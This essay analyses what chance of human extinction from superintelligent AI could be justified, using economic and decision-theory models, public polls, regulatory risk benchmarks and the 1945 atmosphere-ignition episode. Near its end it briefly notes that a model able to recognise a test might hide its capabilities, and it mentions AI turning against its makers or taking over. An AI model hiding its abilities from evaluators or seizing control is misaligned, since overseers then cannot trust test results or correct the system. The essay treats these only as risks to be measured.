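With log utility and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the planner runs the AI for 40 years and accepts a one-in-three chance of killing everyone. Survivors have a utility of 10, and a 67% chance of 10 is worth 6.7, which is more than the certain 6 she would have without AI. If the yearly risk is 2%, she never switches the AI on, whatever her γ, because a year of use adds 10% to consumption but carries a risk equivalent to losing 12%. Jones says he made up both yearly risks to illustrate the trade-off. Since nobody can tell a 1% yearly risk from a 2% one, a planner with log utility could not know whether to run the AI for 40 years or not at all.

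Rich people should also accept less risk than poor people. With a γ of 2, the value of a year of life, v, is 7c − 1, where c is a person's consumption as a multiple of the American average. An American who consumes half the average has a v of 2.5. Even at a 2% yearly risk, she would run the AI for about five years, accepting a total risk of about 10% that the average American would refuse. Someone who consumes ten times the average has a v of 69, and should reject 10% growth unless the yearly risk is below about one in 700. By this reasoning, the wealthy founders of AI companies should be among the people least willing to gamble for more wealth. But Jones told SIEPR that AI entrepreneurs may be more tolerant of risk than the average person.

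### How little growth alone can justify

In his richer model, Jones replaces the yearly danger with a single chance that everyone dies when the planner adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. The planner counts everyone alive in each future year, including people not yet born, but discounts later years. She adopts the AI if the risk is below

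δ* = 1 − U(without AI)/U(with AI),

where U is total discounted utility. This is the break-even rule again, with utility as the measure of value. Jones considers AI that brings 10% growth and AI that makes everybody infinitely rich overnight. For each, he calculates the limit with mortality unchanged and with mortality cut in half:

| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite wealth, half the mortality |
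|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

With a γ of 2, even infinite wealth justifies a risk of at most 7%. It would raise utility from 6 to 7, so if the economy would otherwise never grow again, the limit would be 1 − 6/7, or 14%. But ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, once the planner has discounted the future, which lowers the limit to 7%. Aaronson set his threshold of 2% for answers to humanity's greatest questions, not for money, but it is close to the limit for someone with a γ of 3 who expects AI to bring only wealth.

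If γ is 1 or below, infinite wealth is worth any risk of extinction short of certainty. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of the economic literature uses a γ above 1. His preference is reasonable, but it means that the choice of γ rests partly on whether economists like the results.

Jones's formula can also show how risk-averse someone can be and still accept a given risk. Musk, who has put the risk at 10 to 20%, said the most likely outcome was incredible abundance for all. With Jones's other assumptions, someone who would accept a 20% risk for abundance alone must have a γ below about 1.4, even if the abundance is infinite. For a 10% risk, γ must be below about 1.8.

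### Why longer lives change the answer

With a γ of 2, halving the death rate raises the acceptable extinction risk from 4.9% to 29%. A person can own so much that more hardly matters, but a longer life gives her more years to enjoy what she has. Jones says mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both determine whether people are alive.

The planner in his model discounts the future by 1% a year and loses another 1% to ordinary deaths, so a steady benefit worth 1 a year has a total value of 1/0.02, or 50. If mortality falls to 0.5%, the total rises to 1/0.015, or about 67. Fifty is 75% of 67, so the planner could accept a 25% risk for the lower mortality alone. Faster growth raises the acceptable risk by only a few percentage points.

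Bostrom accepts much more risk than an economist who considers only growth, partly because he expects death rates to fall by far more than half. People who defend AI mainly for its effect on prosperity have a much weaker case than those who expect it to cure aging, unless they are unusually tolerant of risk.

Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the limit. Jones repeated the calculation for infinite wealth with much less discounting. With a γ of 2 and unchanged mortality, the limit fell from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If AI also halved mortality, less discounting raised the limit from 30% to 91%. Part of that rise comes from his assumption that birth rates stay the same, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. He therefore tried a simpler example, in which the same number of people are born every year and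 AI doubles the length of each life, and found a limit of 50%.

Both versions assume that without AI, the death rate would stay the same for as long as humanity exists. If human researchers would eventually halve it themselves, the acceptable risk on a very long view would be much closer to zero.

### What Jones leaves out

In Jones's model, waiting doesn't make AI safer, though Jones says delay may be the best choice if safety research can lower the risk. Bostrom mentions a later extension of the model that includes pauses for safety work. A pause postpones the growth from AI as well as the danger, so it is worthwhile only if the danger falls quickly enough in the meantime.

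Jones's model, like Bostrom's, treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people regard extinction as worse, which could justify lower limits. Readers of the paper added that the benefits of AI would probably not reach everyone equally. Some also doubted that people's spending habits today reveal anything about the welfare of digital minds. Others complained that the mathematics only makes opinions look rigorous, since nobody can measure the most important quantities. That is true of the final percentages, and Jones says he does not mean his results as recommendations. But without the calculation, few people would have guessed that infinite wealth might be worth a risk of only 7%.

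Even someone who would accept a 5% risk from AI should be willing to pay a great deal to reduce it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the same $10 million valuation of a life and finds that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American economic output per head. By comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

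### Diminishing returns from years of life

Jones applies curvature to wealth but, apart from discounting, counts each extra year of a person's life in full. Bostrom applies it to length of life, because many people would rather add ten years to a life of 30 than to a life of 1,390. Studies in health economics suggest that the utility of a lifespan rises roughly with its length to the power of 0.65 to 0.85. Bostrom's middle value is 0.74, which corresponds to a curvature of 0.26. Jones's γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, so the two numbers aren't comparable.

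A simplified calculation, which is not Bostrom's own, shows what curvature does to his 97% limit. Let the utility of L more years be L^(1 − g), where g now stands for curvature and no longer for growth. With 40 years left under the status quo, the break-even risk is 1 − (40/L)^(1 − g):

| Average years left after success | g = 0 | g = 0.26 | g = 0.5 | g = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 97% | 93% | 83% | 30% |
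| 120 | 67% | 56% | 42% | 10% |
| 60 | 33% | 26% | 18% | 4% |

Bostrom's middle value lowers the limit by only four percentage points, and the most cautious value he takes from the studies, 0.35, lowers it to 90%. This fits his conclusion that even substantial risk aversion doesn't radically change the acceptable risk. But a curvature of 0.9 lowers the limit a great deal, especially if success brings decades of extra life instead of centuries.

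Readers can estimate their own curvature from the coin flip. Someone with a g of 0.26 would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double her remaining years, which many people will find reckless. Someone who would accept at most 10% has a g of about 0.85, and would accept up to 42% for 1,400 years. Someone who would accept at most 1% for a doubling would accept up to 5% for 1,400 years. These estimates depend on the same curve holding for lives of any length. The health studies can't confirm that it does, because nobody has ever chosen between an ordinary lifespan and one of 1,400 years.

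In his full model, Bostrom applies curvature to years that he has already discounted and adjusted for quality. Discounting lowers the acceptable risk more than risk aversion does. At 3% a year, the 40 years shrink to about 18 and the 1,400 to about 33. If life after success is no better than life now, discounting lowers the limit from 97% to 44%, and a curvature of 0.26 lowers it further to 35%. Bostrom's main version makes life after success twice as good, which raises those limits to 72% and 61%.

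### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

A person can value money and years in direct proportion to their amount and still dislike gambling. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks ordinary expected utility theory leaves this attitude out. Her *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (2017) summarizes her alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, using the example of choosing between a dull, stable job and a risky start-up.

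The stable job has a utility of 4. The start-up guarantees a utility of at least 1, even if it fails. There is an 80% chance of getting 3 more than that, a 30% chance of a further 2, and a 1% chance of one more on top. Its expected utility is

1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01,

so somebody who follows expected utility narrowly prefers the start-up. Buchak replaces each probability q with a weight r(q), which expresses how much a person cares about a benefit that she may not get. If r(q) = q², an 80% chance counts as 64% and a 30% chance as only 9%. The start-up is then worth 3.10, and the cautious person takes the stable job. A risk-inclined person with r(q) = √q values the start-up at 4.88.

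For superintelligence, extinction has a value of 0 and success has a probability of 1 − p. If V₀ is the value of the status quo and V₁ the value of success, a cautious person who squares probabilities goes ahead when

(1 − p)² × V₁ > V₀.

To accept a 20% risk, she must value success at 1/0.64, or about 1.56 times the status quo. The gap between her and a risk-neutral person widens quickly as the risk grows:

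| Chance of extinction accepted | Risk-neutral: success worth more than | Cautious (r(q) = q²): success worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 times | 1.04 times |
| 10% | 1.11 times | 1.23 times |
| 20% | 1.25 times | 1.56 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |

A founder who used the square-root weighting could accept a 20% risk for a world just 1.12 times as good.

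Orthodox decision theorists hold that only maximizing expected utility is rational. They object, among other things, that people who weight risks as Buchak suggests can accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. Buchak disputes this and argues that such people reason consistently toward what they value. If she is right, two people can agree about the odds and benefits of superintelligence, disagree about whether to build it, and both be rational.

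*Taking risks on behalf of another* sets out three possible rules for which attitude to risk a decision-maker should use when choosing for other people. She may use any rational attitude, she must use the one correct attitude for such choices, or she must follow the attitudes of the people she is choosing for. Only the first rule would let a founder who likes risk impose his own taste on the world. The third fails for future generations, because people who may never exist have no attitudes to follow. Caution seems the safest default when choosing for strangers, since someone who would have liked a bigger gamble can usually forgive a missed opportunity more easily than someone who wanted safety can forgive a disaster.

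Risk aversion doesn't always favor human survival, however. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that giving more weight to worse outcomes can sometimes favor hastening extinction, because a long future might contain terrible suffering that extinction would prevent. Suppose the future has a 70% chance of being worth 100 and a 30% chance of being worth −100. Its expected value is 40. If a risk-averse theory squares the 70% probability to get 0.49, the future's value becomes −100 + 0.49 × 200, or −2, which is slightly worse than extinction at 0.

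Pettigrew doesn't conclude that anyone should act on this, and says many people will take it as a reason to reject the moral assumptions behind it. A reply, *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, points out that people who fear a terrible future could work to prevent the suffering directly. That is a better use of caution than ending humanity. The example also depends on a 30% chance of a future as bad as the good future is good. Still, anyone who rejects a 20% risk of extinction out of risk aversion is assuming that survival is the safe option.

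### One release after another

Häggström's warning about repeating a 2% risk applies to smaller and larger risks too. If each release has an independent chance p of killing everyone, the total risk after n releases is 1 − (1 − p)^n:

| Risk per release | Releases until extinction is more likely than not |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 |
| 1% | 69 |
| 2% | 35 |
| 5% | 14 |
| 10% | 7 |

Someone who wants to keep the total risk from 35 releases to 2% can allow each release only about 0.06%, or one chance in 1,700. Several companies release new models every few months, so 35 releases would not take long.

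The risks from real releases aren't independent. If the main danger is a fatal flaw in a shared training method, and the flaw would cause extinction at the first release, then people who survive that release face little risk from the next 34, and the total risk stays near 2%. But if the flaw becomes fatal only in much stronger systems, a long run of harmless releases is little evidence that later ones are safe, and each of those could carry a risk far above 2%.

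A risk-neutral person may never find a reason to stop. Suppose each release makes the world 3% better and carries an independent 2% risk of extinction. Each release then raises expected value by almost 1% (0.98 × 1.03 = 1.0094). After 200 releases, the expected value is more than six times the starting value, but humanity has less than a 2% chance of having survived. Jones's planner stops because growth becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. Someone who squares probabilities would refuse even the first release, since 0.98² × 1.03 is less than 1.

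### Bankman-Fried's double-or-nothing bet

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, defended risk neutrality more openly than any AI developer has. The economist Tyler Cowen interviewed him in January 2022 for the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*. Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a fairly pure utilitarian, meaning someone who wants the greatest total happiness. When Cowen asked whether such a person should be risk-neutral about social welfare, Bankman-Fried answered, "Yes, that I feel very strongly about."

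Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried questioned whether the second Earth would really double the value, since people might have colonized it anyway, and how anyone could know the odds, but he was willing to set these doubts aside. Cowen objected that repeated play would lead to nonexistence, as in the St. Petersburg paradox, a puzzle about a coin-tossing game that has an infinite expected payoff but usually pays very little. Bankman-Fried replied that it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence" instead.

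His arithmetic is sound. Each round multiplies expected value by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02. After ten rounds there is a 0.12% chance of having 1,024 Earths and a 99.88% chance of having none, for an average of 1.22 Earths. If people keep playing, the average grows without limit while the chance that anyone survives approaches zero. A person who squares probabilities would refuse to play, because 0.51² × 2 is 0.52, which is less than the one Earth they already have.

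Risk neutrality makes more sense for a donor giving away money. A person who gives to the world's poor can expect the second billion dollars to help almost as much as the first, and if he loses everything, other donors remain, while humanity has no backup. The Kelly rule, a standard formula for making wealth grow as fast as possible over many bets, would also have an investor stake only 2% of her wealth on each double-or-nothing bet with a 51% chance of winning. A bet on human survival can't be limited in this way, because extinction always takes everything.

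Bankman-Fried's later history has affected how people read his answer. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for defrauding its customers, as Confino (2024) reported in *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, which had held him up as a positive example on its podcast, wrote in the month of the collapse, "To say the least, we no longer endorse that." Cowen reprinted the exchange in March 2024 in Marginal Revolution's *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024). The fraud illustrates the problem of consent, because his customers had never agreed to his bets. It doesn't refute risk neutrality, since a person's attitude to risk doesn't determine whether they are honest.

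His views also show that risk neutrality need not make someone reckless about extinction. In the same interview, he said he would give his next million dollars to pandemic preparedness, which he considered one of the most important causes for humanity's long-term future. He didn't find research into life extension, the benefit that matters most to Bostrom, very compelling. A risk-neutral person who takes the impersonal view could easily reject a 20% risk of extinction.

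### What accepting 20% implies

Someone who accepts a 20% risk is therefore not necessarily risk-neutral. A cautious person who squares the probability of success would accept it if she thought success would make the world 1.6 times as good, a modest hope for a technology that might end most disease. If Jones's planner has a γ of 3, she would refuse a 20% risk for infinite wealth but accept it for halving the death rate. Someone who expects to live another 1,400 years after a success could have a curvature as high as 0.93 and still accept a 20% risk.

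These explanations are mathematically hard to tell apart. When extinction is worth nothing and the status quo is certain, squaring the probability of success gives the same threshold as taking the square root of each outcome's value. An observer who knows only that a founder would accept a 20% risk of extinction can't work out whether he loves risk, expects a great deal from AI, or both.

The counterfactual argument could also explain why someone who says the risk of extinction is 20% keeps working on AI. Even an extremely risk-averse person might do so if she thought the risk would be higher without her.

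If Tristan Harris's story is true, the unnamed co-founder's answer would be easier to interpret, because the gamble was hypothetical and he couldn't say that rivals left him no choice. But the "utopia" on offer could be worth far more than 1.56 times the present world, so a cautious person who took the word seriously might give the same answer.

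## How much risk the public and safety standards accept

The risk limits in Jones's and Bostrom's models come from assumptions about what people value. Few surveys have asked people directly what chance of catastrophe they would accept in return for AI's benefits, and the most informative one covers only Australia.

### Asking people for their limit

The Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence covered 933 Australians. Its technical report dates from November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). The psychologist Michael Noetel reported in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026) that half of the respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for a future in which AI solved climate change and extended lifespans by 20 years.

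Bostrom's simplest rule implies that someone with 40 years left to live should accept up to a 33% chance of death to gain another 20. Ordinary risk aversion can't explain the gap between that figure and the 1% risk that people refused. In the simplified calculation from the previous section, a person would need a curvature of about 0.975 to refuse a 1% risk for that reason alone, compared with Bostrom's middle value of 0.26. More likely, the people who refused were thinking of their children or of humanity as a whole, or didn't believe that AI would deliver the benefits. "Catastrophic" also covers disasters that most people would survive, so some respondents may have refused a chance of extinction much smaller than 1%.

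The other half did not rule out a 1% risk, so the survey found no consensus against accepting that risk. If these respondents understood the question to be about extinction, they were willing to consider 82 million expected deaths.

Australians in the same survey agreed more about waiting, with 80% supporting a ten-year delay to advanced AI to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supporting even a 50-year delay. If catastrophe means extinction and people would receive the benefits as soon as AI arrived, 95% of people now alive would live to see them without a delay, compared with about 92% after a ten-year delay, because around 7% would die in the meantime. Most respondents therefore chose the option that Bostrom's person-affecting view would narrowly reject, and many of those who supported a 50-year delay would probably not live to see it end.

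*Quick polls on AGI doom*, an informal poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked at what probability of doom developing artificial general intelligence becomes unacceptable. The median answer was 1%, but only five to seven people answered, all of them volunteers from a community that worries about AI more than most. One participant answered 80%, largely because they counted a peaceful takeover by AI as doom and expected the AI to help people afterward. Another objected to setting any number, arguing that this amounts to deciding how many people you are willing to kill on average.

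### Polls about speed and control

Larger polls cover a different question, whether AI is moving too fast. In a September 2026 survey by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and the same share wanted it to prioritize protecting workers, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

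People can want AI to slow down for reasons other than the risk of extinction. A Minnesota truck driver told the Associated Press that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a poll of 2,051 American adults from the same month, which found that most wanted to slow AI down but few wanted to stop it. Superintelligence is less popular than AI in general. In an undated poll by the research company Public First, 23% of Americans thought trying to create it was a good idea, and 44% had not known that leading laboratories were trying to do so.

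Bostrom's model predicts that old and sick people should accept more risk than young and healthy ones. The AP-NORC poll weakly supports this. In that poll, 70% of adults under 30 thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). But opinions in the CBS News poll did not closely follow age, and in Australia older people seem at least as cautious as the young. When Minderoo, an Australian philanthropic foundation, asked about regulation in January 2026 for its report *Data Privacy Data Centres and Copyright*, 56% of people under 30 preferred a balance between protection and innovation, compared with 47% of those aged 60 and over.

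Young people may also want a slower pace because they think the danger is greater. Roy Morgan (2025), an Australian polling company, surveyed 1,413 adults that October and found that 25% believed AI posed a risk of human extinction within 20 years, including 32% of those aged 25 to 34 and 21% of those aged 65 and over. A 30-year-old and a 70-year-old willing to accept the same maximum risk could therefore give different answers about speed. To test Bostrom's prediction, a pollster would have to give everyone the same odds and benefits and compare their answers by age and health. None of these polls did that, and none asked the same question in several countries.

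Small changes in a poll's wording can produce large differences in its results. In a Minderoo poll, 36% of Australians wanted strict rules for AI when they could also choose balanced or minimal ones, but 69% chose strict regulation when there were only two options. The two-option question forced people who preferred a compromise to take a side. In 2023, YouGov tested three versions of a question about pausing AI. The original version was not neutral, because it included the statement that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause and quoted their fear of "profound risks to society and humanity".

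Answers to questions about tiny probabilities probably depend even more on wording, because few people have a feel for the difference between 1% and 0.01%. Respondents might refuse 82 million expected deaths but accept a 99% chance of a cure for aging, although both can describe the same gamble. The Australian results are good evidence that many people have a limit far below Bostrom's, but not that the public's limit is exactly 1%.

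### What regulators allow

No government appears to have set a maximum acceptable probability of human extinction from AI. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) noted that it was still unclear in August 2025 which thresholds of any kind would suit advanced AI. AI companies set their own thresholds, but these mostly concern what a model can do. The first version of OpenAI's rules, as Häggström describes it, rated a model's dangerous abilities from low to critical in four areas. A "high" rating for hacking is not an estimate of how likely the model is to kill anyone.

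Regulators of older technologies do use probabilities. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a benchmark for damage to a reactor's core, the US Federal Aviation Administration has one for failures that would destroy an airliner, and Britain's Health and Safety Executive has several for industrial risks:

| Event | Benchmark | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Serious damage to a reactor core (US) | 1 in 10,000 | Per reactor per year |
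| Failure that would destroy an airliner (US) | 1 in a billion | Per cause, per flight hour |
| Death of a member of the public from an industrial activity (UK): upper limit | 1 in 10,000 | Per person per year |
| The same death: low enough to be broadly acceptable | 1 in a million | Per person per year |
| Industrial accident that kills 50 people or more (UK) | 1 in 5,000 | Per year |

Comparisons of risk depend heavily on the units. A chance of one in a billion per hour comes to about one in 114,000 over a year of nonstop flying. Noetel's headline comparison has a similar problem, because it sets a risk per flight against a risk over decades. He reports that 94% of Australians expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is one in 30 million per flight, and that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier. But his expert forecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe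 at 2 to 12% by 2100. Spread over 75 years, 2% is about 0.027% a year, which is 8,000 times the risk of a single flight but only 400 times the yearly risk for someone who takes 20 flights a year. On these estimates AI is much more dangerous than flying either way, but the multiple depends on how often people fly.

The British limits on individual risk would also mislead regulators who applied them to extinction. A one-in-a-million yearly chance that everyone dies would give each person a risk that the regulator considers broadly acceptable. But *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) suggests that people may accept a higher risk of their own death than humanity should accept of its extinction, because a person who dies can leave children behind. It adds that if a few people choose for everyone, humanity can take more risk than the typical person would want.

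The British benchmark for large accidents takes account of scale. It applies a limit of one in 5,000 a year to an accident that kills 50 people, which is 0.01 expected deaths a year. For an accident that kills 8.2 billion people, the same expected toll would mean a yearly chance of about one in 820 billion. The benchmark was never meant for extinction, and extending it this far is speculative. But anyone who thinks regulators should treat every expected death alike would arrive at a far stricter limit than AI critics usually propose.

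### Russell's one in 100 million

Stuart Russell has urged governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence, according to NDTV. He reasons that if society accepts a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow", in a quotation from *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025). He doesn't repeat "per year" for extinction, but the comparison implies it, and Shortform's summary of his interview with Steven Bartlett gives the limit as "less than 1 in 100 million annually".

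Russell's multiples imply that AI now carries a yearly risk of about 0.1%, the equivalent of a 10% risk spread over a century. Most of the estimates in circulation are higher. The table converts them to yearly risks, as before, and compares them with his limit:

| Estimate | Time span | Yearly risk | Multiple of one in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger: at least 10% (extinction) | 10 years | 1.05% | 1 million |
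| Amodei: 25% (things going "really, really badly") | 10 years, assumed | 2.8% | 2.8 million |
| Hinton: 10% (extinction) | 30 years | 0.35% | 350,000 |
| Noetel's forecasters: 2% (catastrophe) | 75 years | 0.027% | 27,000 |
| Noetel's forecasters: 12% (catastrophe) | 75 years | 0.17% | 170,000 |

The figures for Amodei and the forecasters cover more than extinction, so their multiples are too high by an unknown amount. If most of the danger comes when someone launches the first superintelligence, it is simpler to convert Russell's annual limit into a total instead. One in 100 million a year adds up to about one in a million over a century. A single 10% risk equals the total his limit would allow over more than ten million years.

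The basis for the limit is weaker than its precision suggests. Russell's figure for meltdowns is 1,000 times stricter than the American benchmark for core damage, although some newer reactor designs come close to it on paper. He also gives no reason for making extinction only 10 to 100 times less acceptable than a meltdown, when it would kill vastly more people. If he had started from the American benchmark and kept the same factor, his limit would have been between one in 100,000 and one in a million a year. Hubinger's minimum would still exceed that by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, so Russell's conclusion would hold from either starting point. But it depends on his estimate of the danger, and LeCun, who has put the total risk below 0.01%, could accept a limit of one in 100,000 a year and keep developing AI.

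### Eight thousand deaths

Häggström's figure of 8,000 expected deaths, for an AI model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, comes from a single multiplication:

8 × 10⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 8,000.

A company would not be allowed to sell a new product with an expected death toll of 8,000. An AI system with a very small chance of causing human extinction could have the same expected toll, but it would almost certainly kill nobody, whereas an ordinary dangerous product would kill roughly 8,000 people every time.

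Häggström hesitates to rely on the expected number of lives lost alone, partly because counting future generations makes the expected loss enormous even for tiny risks. Bostrom has conservatively estimated that 10¹⁶ people could live on Earth in the future, so a one-in-a-million risk of extinction means an expected loss of ten billion lives. Under some of Bostrom's estimates for a civilization that spreads through space, even a 10⁻³⁰ chance would mean an expected loss of trillions, and Häggström notes that anyone who took this literally could hardly cross a street. He therefore prefers to argue from the danger to people alive today.

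A supporter of faster development could object that a strict limit ignores the benefits. A one-in-a-million risk of extinction amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths among people now alive. About 170,000 people die each day, so 8,000 die roughly every 68 minutes. If superintelligence could prevent nearly all of those deaths, bringing it forward by two hours would save more people now alive than the risk would be expected to kill. Caution about nuclear power has arguably led to more deaths in a similar way, because countries that built fewer reactors burned more coal, which kills far more people through air pollution than reactors do.

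Regulators do give some weight to benefits and costs, however. Between the two British limits for individuals, a company may impose a risk if reducing it further would cost far more than the reduction is worth. Above the upper limit, benefits justify the risk only in exceptional circumstances. Similar rules for AI would let a very useful model carry somewhat more risk than a trivial one, without letting a company justify a 10% chance of extinction by promising enough benefits.

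The objection is also much stronger for superintelligence as a whole than for one release. A slightly better chatbot will not prevent most deaths, so its benefits would be far too small to justify 8,000 expected deaths. The people in the Australian survey who supported a ten-year delay evidently considered waiting an acceptable way to reduce the risk, even if it meant losing some benefits.

### The atmosphere in 1945

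Häggström compares the danger from AI with the fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of an explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. This would release more heat, which would fuse more nitrogen, until the whole atmosphere burned. Teller's colleague Hans Bethe soon calculated that this would not happen.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin later set out the calculation in a report. They compared the energy that fusion could release at a given temperature with the energy that the hot gas would lose as radiation. When the losses are larger, the gas cools and the reaction dies out. They found that the losses were larger even under assumptions that favored ignition. The version of the report that Häggström cites dates from 1946, after the first test, code-named Trinity, in July 1945. The people who approved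 the test may have relied on the same physics, but they can't have read that version. Häggström nonetheless treats its closing call for further work, which cited "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations", as a warning that the project ignored.

Popular accounts often say that the physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, accepted odds of three in a million. The number comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed him. By her account, he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been greater than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. That would make the number a limit on acceptable risk, nearly 7,000 times stricter than Aaronson's 2%. In a world of about 2.3 billion people, a risk of that size would have meant some 6,900 expected deaths, close to Häggström's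 8,000.

There are good reasons to doubt the story. Bethe later denied that anyone had found such a probability and said that ignition was impossible. Comparing energy gains and losses also gives a safety margin rather than a probability, so it is hard to see how the physicists could have arrived at "slightly less than three in a million". In his memoir, Compton recalled insisting on a firm conclusion that the bomb could not ignite the air or the sea.

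Even a good calculation can be wrong because the people who made it overlooked something. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with about two and a half times the expected force because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. Suppose engineers calculate that an AI system has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that their reasoning is wrong, in which case the risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about one in 100,000, or 1,000 times Russell's looser limit. To meet a limit as strict as his, developers would need something close to a proof that the system is safe. That requirement suits Russell's own research, since the center he founded at Berkeley promotes "provably beneficial" AI, according to Bove.

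Nobody has a calculation for superintelligence like the one physicists made to check whether a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere. The physicists knew which reactions could occur and could put an upper bound on the energy they would release. AI developers have no equation that relates a model's design to its chance of taking over, so they rely largely on tests. Häggström points out that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and that a model able to recognize a test might hide what it can do.

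Some researchers want to borrow the methods of the nuclear industry instead. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes examining the pathways from an AI system to serious harm, and criticizes current methods for testing selectively and leaving assumptions undocumented. Nuclear engineers can use long records of similar parts to estimate how often a reactor's pump or valve will fail. There are no such records for estimating whether an AI system more capable than its makers would turn against them, which is the most important step toward extinction.
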